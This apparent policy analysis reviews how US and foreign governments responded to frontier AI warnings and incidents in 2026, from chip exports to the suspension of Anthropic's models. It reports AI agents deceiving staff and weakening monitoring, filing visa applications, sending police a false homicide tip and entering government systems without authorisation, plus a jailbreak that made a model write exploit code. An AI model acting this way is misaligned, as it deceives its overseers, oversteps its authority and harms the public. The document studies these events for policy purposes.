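Party can't easily explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because he is a Democrat and a Democratic legislature had passed the bill. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation. Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered too few models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest. SB 53 left out SB 1047's testing and shutdown duties, and Anthropic endorsed it. Still, a governor might protect his state's most valuable industry without being lobbied. Some academics and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed SB 1047.

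The employees had asked for a security measure rather than a halt, and they still lost. This counts against the idea that governments readily adopt security measures when insiders warn them. American companies would have borne the costs of testing. Some measures aimed at China do not impose such costs, but chip controls do.

### Nvidia's chips

Trump refuses to slow American companies because China might overtake them, yet his administration agreed to let Chinese companies buy the chips they need to catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump before the December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent was to receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and the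 Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China, so the policy gave China less than you would expect from the headline number. But officials who feared losing a short lead would have had good reason to refuse the licences, unless they expected the sales to help America.

Some did expect that, including Sacks, who wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips. This is a real strategic argument, and he might have made it without Nvidia's lobbying. Meeks suggested instead that Trump was using export controls as leverage in tariff talks. Huang lobbied and then got what he wanted, which is consistent with all three explanations.

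Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had smuggled chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department, according to the New York Times. A Commerce spokesman said that officials had followed proper procedure. Spending totals can't provide evidence like this, of a documented contact followed by a change in a case. The handover may still have had an ordinary legal reason.

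On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors.

The administration tightened some controls even as Trump was defending Huang. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed on a list that restricts American exports to the company. In Congress, members of both parties wanted to add several proposals to the annual defence bill. One would bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Another, the Chip Security Act, is part of a wider effort to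 prevent smuggling. Meanwhile, Nvidia looked for lobbyists with ties to Democrats and promised to make some overseas customers verify where its chips are.

Amodei had warned about chip sales in January, without success. By November the chips were no more dangerous, but the spy scandal had made selling them much harder to defend. Members of Congress had supported tighter controls before the scandal broke, so it strengthened an existing campaign. It also suggests that lobbying works best when an issue gets little attention.

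### A company writes its own rules

In October 2026, Anthropic lobbied for a law on its own industry by giving a few congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53.

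The government would have only narrow power to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, and could do so only if officials could foresee an "imminent" danger that a model would kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft covers escape, which is a form of loss of control, a danger that most official measures leave out. But it requires the danger to be "imminent". SB 53 uses similar figures for deaths and damage, yet requires companies to plan for foreseeable and material risks even if they are not about to happen. In September Amodei had warned about what swarms of AI agents might be able to do in 6 to 12 months. A court could reasonably decide that a danger that far away was not imminent. By the time it was, the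 agents might already have escaped, and an order against the company might not stop them.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make it harder to suspend dangerous models than it is under current law. The June export order supports his concern, since the Commerce Department used it to force two of Anthropic's models offline without asking a judge first. Other critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft gave officials less power than the bill that Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating, which would let the government block a model first and leave the company to challenge the decision in court.

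After the Commerce order and the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a court involved. A modest bill might also have a better chance of becoming law under Trump. But the narrow threshold would protect Anthropic's products as well as its rights. Ten days after Politico's report, the company published documents for its planned stock market listing, in which it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If Anthropic believes this, it has reason to want the government to be able to act before the danger is imminent.

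Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, responded to the criticism by saying the company would change the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds. Amodei opposed a broad federal override in his November essay, which was consistent with the promise on state laws.

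## What was adopted: security measures, disclosure duties and halts

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline within hours, without needing a judge's approval. That is why Anthropic's draft bill would require a court to approve such orders. The government rarely compelled companies in this way. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December, so the response came from the president and his agencies, who mostly asked companies to cooperate.

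### Eleven federal measures

The table places the federal measures of 2026 on the scale from dismissal, through inquiry, disclosure duties, security measures and release restrictions, to a training halt.

| Date | Measure | Rung | Force on companies | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Security measure | Voluntary | Cybersecurity and American leadership in AI |
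| 12 June | Export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lifted on 30 June | Release restriction | Binding, with criminal penalties | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| Late June | Request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners | Release restriction | Voluntary | The model's advanced capabilities |
| 14 July | Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Security measure | Voluntary | Finding and repairing software flaws |
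| Early August | Review of models before release | Security measure | Voluntary | Advanced ability to attack computers |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Security measure | Voluntary | The companies' responsibilities to Americans |
| 29 September | Executive Order 14434 | None (official wording) | None | A new "era of Super Intelligence" |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Inquiry | None so far | Keeping America's lead and protecting Americans |
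| 9 October | Call for immediate disclosure of incidents | Disclosure duty, if binding | Unclear | Repairing harm quickly |
| Mid-October | FTC subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry | Binding | Possible breaches of consumer protection law |
| 16 October | Ten practices for incidents in training and testing | Security measure | Voluntary | AI agents acting without instructions |

Three more federal actions don't fit on the ladder. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk penalised a company for its conditions of sale. A Homeland Security order dated 24 July removed products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The order protects the government's own computers but changes nothing at American laboratories. In September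 the government ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed the order by mid-October, according to Telegraph sources cited in *Cyber & Tech Digest* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI. That order reduced outside testing for a few weeks, around the time Trump signed an accord promising more of it.

By simple count, warnings produced security measures more often than a halt. Five of the eleven entries are security measures and none is a training halt, since the release restrictions applied to models that were already finished. But Gold Eagle and the August review only carried out instructions in the June order, so the five entries come from three decisions. Also, none of the five requires developers to do anything. The government compelled companies only through the export order, which interferes more than a security measure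 does, and through the FTC's subpoenas, which interfere less. Officials who dislike regulation may favour security measures partly because such measures can be voluntary.

### How Commerce took two models offline

Ten days before the suspension, Trump signed an order that seemed to rule it out. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, to run classified tests of how well models can attack computers. If a model passes a threshold, its developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom officials help to select. The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and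 Security Executive Order* (2026).

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

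At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The official concern was therefore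 misuse by a foreign rival, a danger that an administration preoccupied with China readily accepts.

The June order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing did not protect Anthropic from export controls, because those controls rest on a statute and section 5 of the order left agencies' existing powers intact. Transformer's commentary *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the administration for bypassing its own voluntary scheme in favor of "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

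The legal theory was a stretch. Commerce had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology in itself, separately from its weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told industry that using software remotely was not an export. A person abroad who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce would probably reply that a rival could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

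An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to decide whether they were lawful.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In later tests, the company found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the older and smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the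 same exploit.

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in that finding, but some evidence from the government's side supports it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the centre's findings do little to justify the suspension, though some of its testing may have happened after it.

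Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, which had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Under Lutnick's terms, reported in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. Although the government had disclaimed any system of approval four weeks earlier, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and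 approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

The repair probably wasn't the only reason the suspension ended. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two members of Congress from each party asked Lutnick for his evidence, his legal basis and his criteria for restoring access. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day of the first concession, though this may be a coincidence. Rozenshtein had predicted that the government would want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American industry.

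Amazon's researchers, whose report set off the suspension, were describing another company's product, so theirs was not an insider warning as defined here. Anthropic had said in April that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely, which must have made the researchers' report easier to believe. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually agree. An executive might reasonably conclude that being candid about a model's dangers makes it easier for officials to suspend it.

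Hostility to Anthropic may have played a part too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But they asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with them, to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. OpenAI complied but objected that this should not become normal. The requests to both companies suggest a real fear of cyberattacks. Officials' worse relations with Anthropic may explain why they threatened it with prosecution but made only a request of OpenAI.

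The administration pulled America's strongest models off the market despite fears of losing the AI race to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order hurt the US in that race, since it could persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. Officials presumably thought that keeping the models away from rivals would help the US win, or that a halt of a few weeks would do little harm.

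### From misuse to loss of control

Until late September, nearly every measure addressed the risk that people would use AI to attack computers. Gold Eagle, led by the Treasury, helps agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies coordinate repairs to software flaws that advanced models discover. The August review applies only to models that do well enough on the NSA's classified tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It exempts models whose weights anyone can download, however capable they are, including those made by Chinese companies. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, had urged the administration to preserve access to such models. The administration briefed the leading companies on the framework but reportedly has no plans to publish it, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it is.

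The review also comes too late to prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Under the June order, government access begins at most 30 days before a developer plans to share a model with other trusted partners, and a model can escape long before that.

The accord of 29 September went further. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Lau and colleagues. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies said they would try to ensure their tools do not hack other systems "in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported from a copy Trump posted. Those terms cover loss of control, but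 Trump, who had just called an AI takeover a hoax, may have found them easier to accept because unintended hacking sounds like a product defect.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 the same day. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The change gives officials no new authority over AI models.

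The ten practices of 16 October address loss of control most directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote them for cases where an AI agent takes significant actions during training or testing that nobody told it to take. According to Lau and colleagues, the agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of agents' reach. Four days later, OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring.

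So the advice was well aimed, but it was voluntary. The NIST centre that tests frontier models had also lost its director in July, three months after he took the job. In the threshold model, whether such practices can substitute for a halt depends on the share of the damage that containment prevents. OpenAI's report is a reason to doubt that containment prevents most of the damage, although the company did notice what its agents had done.

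### Who has to report an accident

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play. It will also review how agencies learn about AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and how they could respond better, including with their existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

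As he took the job, Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would put America in a better position to deal with the other risks. He could still recommend strict reporting or testing, but he is unlikely to recommend a training halt, which he would see as creating the greatest risk.

On 9 October the Force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. Two summaries of the same Axios report differ on whether disclosure was mandatory. ASPI wrote that the administration "now requires" disclosure, while Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin wrote that the Force "called on" companies to disclose. Neither summary mentions a law that would make disclosure compulsory or a penalty for failing to disclose. In November the Force was still discussing how to get companies to report, so disclosure was probably requested rather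 than required.

The companies were already disclosing a lot, but they chose when and how. On 9 October Anthropic revealed that its agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee for public data on a state government website. It did not confirm until 26 October that the state was Georgia and that the data concerned voters. The data was public, so the harm may have been small, but a binding rule would not have let the company decide when to name the state. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called that week for a legal duty to tell victims when a rogue AI agent breaches their systems.

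The FTC's subpoenas do carry legal force. The agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents and their safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, so it could punish a company for misleading customers about safety. It has no obvious way to punish a company for building something dangerous if the company discloses the danger. Eight state attorneys general took a similar approach on 14 October and sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading people about ChatGPT's safety.

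Employees could be another source of information, but no federal measure on the list protects them. In October OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had raised safety concerns in a letter to its board and posted the letter on X. OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. Officials who rely on companies to report their own accidents cannot independently judge that explanation, and whether or not it is true, the researchers' colleagues now have a reason to keep quiet.

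### The halts companies chose, and the ones others wanted

Only the companies themselves stopped any training in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and kept its largest planned run on hold until late that month. On 25 September it paused training of its most capable models, as reports emerged that its agents had entered government websites. Three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of safety concerns. Anthropic postponed pretraining of a model from November to January, which was a milder step because it had not started on that model.

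OpenAI paused when Anthropic and Google were close behind it, which weakens the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But it acted after its own systems had misbehaved. The New York Times reported that its executives had earlier dismissed staff complaints about weak oversight, so accidents seem to have influenced the company more than its employees' warnings did. OpenAI could also resume whenever it liked, which a binding halt would not allow.

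In September, Republican-run Florida came closest to such a halt when it sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. This fits the definition of a training halt, though for a single developer, because it would bind the company until it met a condition. It also departs from the party split in Congress, where no Republican sponsored a halt. If Florida succeeded, OpenAI's competitors would gain an advantage, and OpenAI could object that the state was deciding national policy. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposed pause would avoid both problems by covering every developer, but it needs an act of Congress and probably a president willing to sign it.

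Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing of 26 October that some bills could nationalise frontier AI systems or require companies to shut them down. Companies list remote risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected either outcome.

A joint slowdown faces a different obstacle. Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four paying customers filed a proposed class action accusing the leading AI companies of unlawful coordination. The claim has some force, because competitors who agree to sell less, or to improve their products more slowly, usually harm their customers. The companies can answer that they endorsed an idea in public and made no agreement. That defence works best for a company that stops alone, as OpenAI did on 25 September, and worst for a coordinated slowdown in which no company would fall behind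 its rivals.

The lawsuit therefore pushes companies towards the version of a pause that costs them most. The president could remove much of the risk by approving an agreement under the Defense Production Act. The terms that Lau and colleagues list from the September accord don't mention the pace of development, though the companies' chief executives were in the White House to sign it and four of them had just endorsed slowing down.

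### Would the measures have come anyway?

The clearinghouse and the voluntary review would have come without the Hugging Face attack, the July letter on pacing or Coxon's resignation, because Trump's June order required both. It gave officials 30 days to set up the clearinghouse and 60 days to design the review, which meant early July and the start of August. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, appeared on 14 July and the review around 3 August.

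An earlier insider warning, Anthropic's about Mythos, did influence the June order. Anthropic said at the end of June that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the order. That work would have begun in the second half of April, soon after Anthropic held Mythos back. Anthropic has an interest in looking influential, but the order deals with the same abilities it had warned about, and Treasury and the Federal Reserve had reacted to Mythos within days. Industry lobbying reportedly delayed the order in late May, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the shelved draft as nearly identical to the signed order, so the response to the warning changed little.

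The accord's timing fits Amodei's essay and the news about government websites equally well, so its content is the best evidence of the essay's influence. The accord includes the outside scrutiny Amodei had offered but not the slower pace he had asked for. Trump could accept the part of the warning that would delay the companies only a little. The election, five weeks away, may also have mattered.

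The ten practices closely reflect the accidents. The agencies wrote about agents acting without instructions during testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic had been admitting since July. Specialists at the NSA would probably have wanted such guidance even if no employee had resigned. The FTC's inquiry is even less likely to be a response to warnings, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Super Intelligence Force looks like a response to public worry more than to any particular event, since Trump first promised an "AI Force" on 19 September, eleven days after Coxon's resignation, in a post that also blamed Democrats for the alarm.

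### Could export controls become a halt?

In July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the June order's procedure. A developer that knows about the 18 days has good reason to volunteer. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order sets up lasting procedures, including the classified tests and a government-run window for review. A later administration could make both compulsory if Congress gave it the authority.

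It would take several more steps for this to become a training halt. If Commerce refused every licence, companies couldn't sell new models to foreigners and might again have to withdraw them from everyone. Anthropic warned that applying June's standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases. Companies pay for training partly out of expected sales, so a long enough ban on releases would eventually slow training too. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, speculated at the time that people who fear extinction from AI, perhaps including some at Anthropic, might welcome the suspension because it could slow training.

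But a company could keep training models for its own use, which insiders fear most because an unreleased model can help to build its successor. To prevent this, the Commerce Department would have to control the model weights, which Rozenshtein considers the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. American staff could still continue the work, and he warns that barring foreign researchers might remove some of the people best able to fix the problem, which could leave the laboratory slower and less safe.

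The courts may also narrow the power. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked whether he had skipped a public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler told the committee that letters to individual companies don't need the review by other departments that licence applications get. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters. Such letters would make it easier for a president to impose a halt or to punish a single company, and the June order could be read either way.

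Congress might strengthen this power because of concerns about China. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. If the Senate also passed the bill, the Commerce Department would have a much firmer legal basis for the part of the June letter that lawyers found weakest. It could then cut off foreign users' access to a model again without having to argue that a chatbot's answer is an export.

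## How governments outside the United States responded

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, European governments and companies lost access along with everyone else. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, asked for cooperation and said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Allied reactions were mixed because Washington had shown that it could decide who uses the best models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

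Governments outside the United States heard the same insider warnings as Washington and saw the same accidents. But most of them have no company near the frontier, so they have no lead to lose, and Trump's cues to his party carry less weight with their voters. If they had demanded a halt, that would suggest that party politics and the framing of AI as a race with China explain most of Washington's refusal to do so.

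### Twenty governments sign a call

On 21 September 2026, 13 days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

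The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation, and that leading scientists and executives feared development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

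Nearly all of this consists of security measures and disclosure duties. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not explicitly suggest slowing down, although Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all just done so. The proposed meetings come closest to a halt, because states meeting over a dangerous model could decide to stop the next one. But the leaders promised only to explore a body that might hold such meetings. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that their statement isn't binding and specifies no thresholds. The statement also uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, which can't compel one another.

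The signatories included conservatives, Germany's Friedrich Merz and Finland's Petteri Orpo, as well as leaders of left-wing parties, Spain's Pedro Sánchez and Australia's Anthony Albanese. Taking loss of control seriously is evidently not a left-wing position everywhere, though the statement has no legal force, so signing it required little commitment.

In November French president Emmanuel Macron held a follow-up meeting with about fifty participants, some by video. They included the leaders of Britain, Japan and Canada, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Altman and Amodei, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The resulting declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is more detailed than the September statement. Developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt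 their models. Evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as misuse. Governments also plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Insiders had asked their own employers for something similar in June 2024.

The French presidency set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Ten days later, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

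### The European Union, Britain and Australia

The EU has binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, ordering a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. EU whistleblower rules now protect people who report breaches of the act. American insiders have some protection under California's SB 53, but no federal whistleblower law is written specifically for AI workers.

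Europe's strongest power is to restrict a model's release. The European Commission could do so because of the risk of losing control of the model, whereas the US Commerce Department would have to argue that a foreign army might get it. But the Commission can't stop a training run in California, and it probably has no power over models that companies use only internally, which are what insiders worry about most.

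There is no public sign that the Commission has forced a withdrawal. Altman and Amodei attended the Paris meeting three months after the powers took effect, and accounts of it mention no dispute over a withdrawal. The Commission could still be using less visible powers, such as requesting documents, which it does not have to announce.

European officials have competitive aims too. In July the Commission's AI Office published advice from more than 100 experts on how Europe could improve its competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI (European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026)). This is mostly a wish to depend less on others rather than a fear of losing first place. Companies also argue differently in Europe. Anthropic cited competition with China in its 2025 proposals to the White House, but in the European debate in September 2026, it and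 Google DeepMind presented competition as the danger. They asked for industry-led standards that would avoid a "race to the bottom", according to Borak's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026).

Britain's slowness to regulate frontier AI is harder to blame on party politics or on framing AI as a race with China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's update on AI a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier models.

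British ministers have offered expertise. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that Britain's AI Security Institute could help, and he plans to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews. The institute relies on American companies sharing their models voluntarily, and for a few weeks in the autumn Washington stopped them from doing so, as another measure to control who sees the models. In early 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying their bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. If that is right, the American framing of AI as a race affects Britain even though British ministers have little reason to fear losing a race themselves.

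Australia opened an inquiry after an OpenAI agent entered government systems. In September, its parliament received an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists the bill among the month's main developments. Control over Australian data centres could matter if a runaway agent were operating in one, but it wouldn't affect training in the United States.

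### China

China has frontier developers and a government that could order them to stop. Companies there have to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. In September 2026 the authorities issued version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, not law. The first version, issued in 2024, two years before Trump called loss of control a hoax, listed the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

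Chinese companies disclose little about how they handle such risks. ASPI cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The developers published a safety result for only 31 of the models, and for only nine of those by the time of release. They may have shown regulators more than they published, so these counts are better evidence about openness than about safety.

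China's security ministry reacted to the warnings by issuing one of its own about AI, while its foreign ministry criticised fearmongering. These positions may be compatible if officials worry about misuse but doubt the most extreme forecasts. In May, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described the Chinese and US governments as worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

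China has had a plan to lead the world in AI since 2017. In public, its officials have tended to speak of partnership, in contrast to Mike Johnson's claim that regulation means losing. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Asia Times (2026) found open race talk among state media and commentators, who said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its advantage, and that more American restrictions would only make China more self-sufficient.

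The difference may be strategic. China trails in chips, so it would gain from any agreement that slowed the leader and can recommend cooperation without giving up much. Beijing hasn't halted its own laboratories either, or offered to.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and they made the plans more specific in Washington in September. Both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI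 Dialogue". Neither side promised to limit AI development.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue now existed. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and warn each other promptly about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). It is unclear whether a formal round took place by the end of the month.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asked how the new agreement fitted with the contest over AI, Bessent said "there's nothing to do with competition"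 in a rule both sides accept (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

His reasoning would apply to training as well. The argument that slowing down means losing assumes the other side keeps going. If both stop, each keeps its position, and a halt becomes worthwhile at a much lower probability in the threshold model. The obvious objection is that China might cheat.

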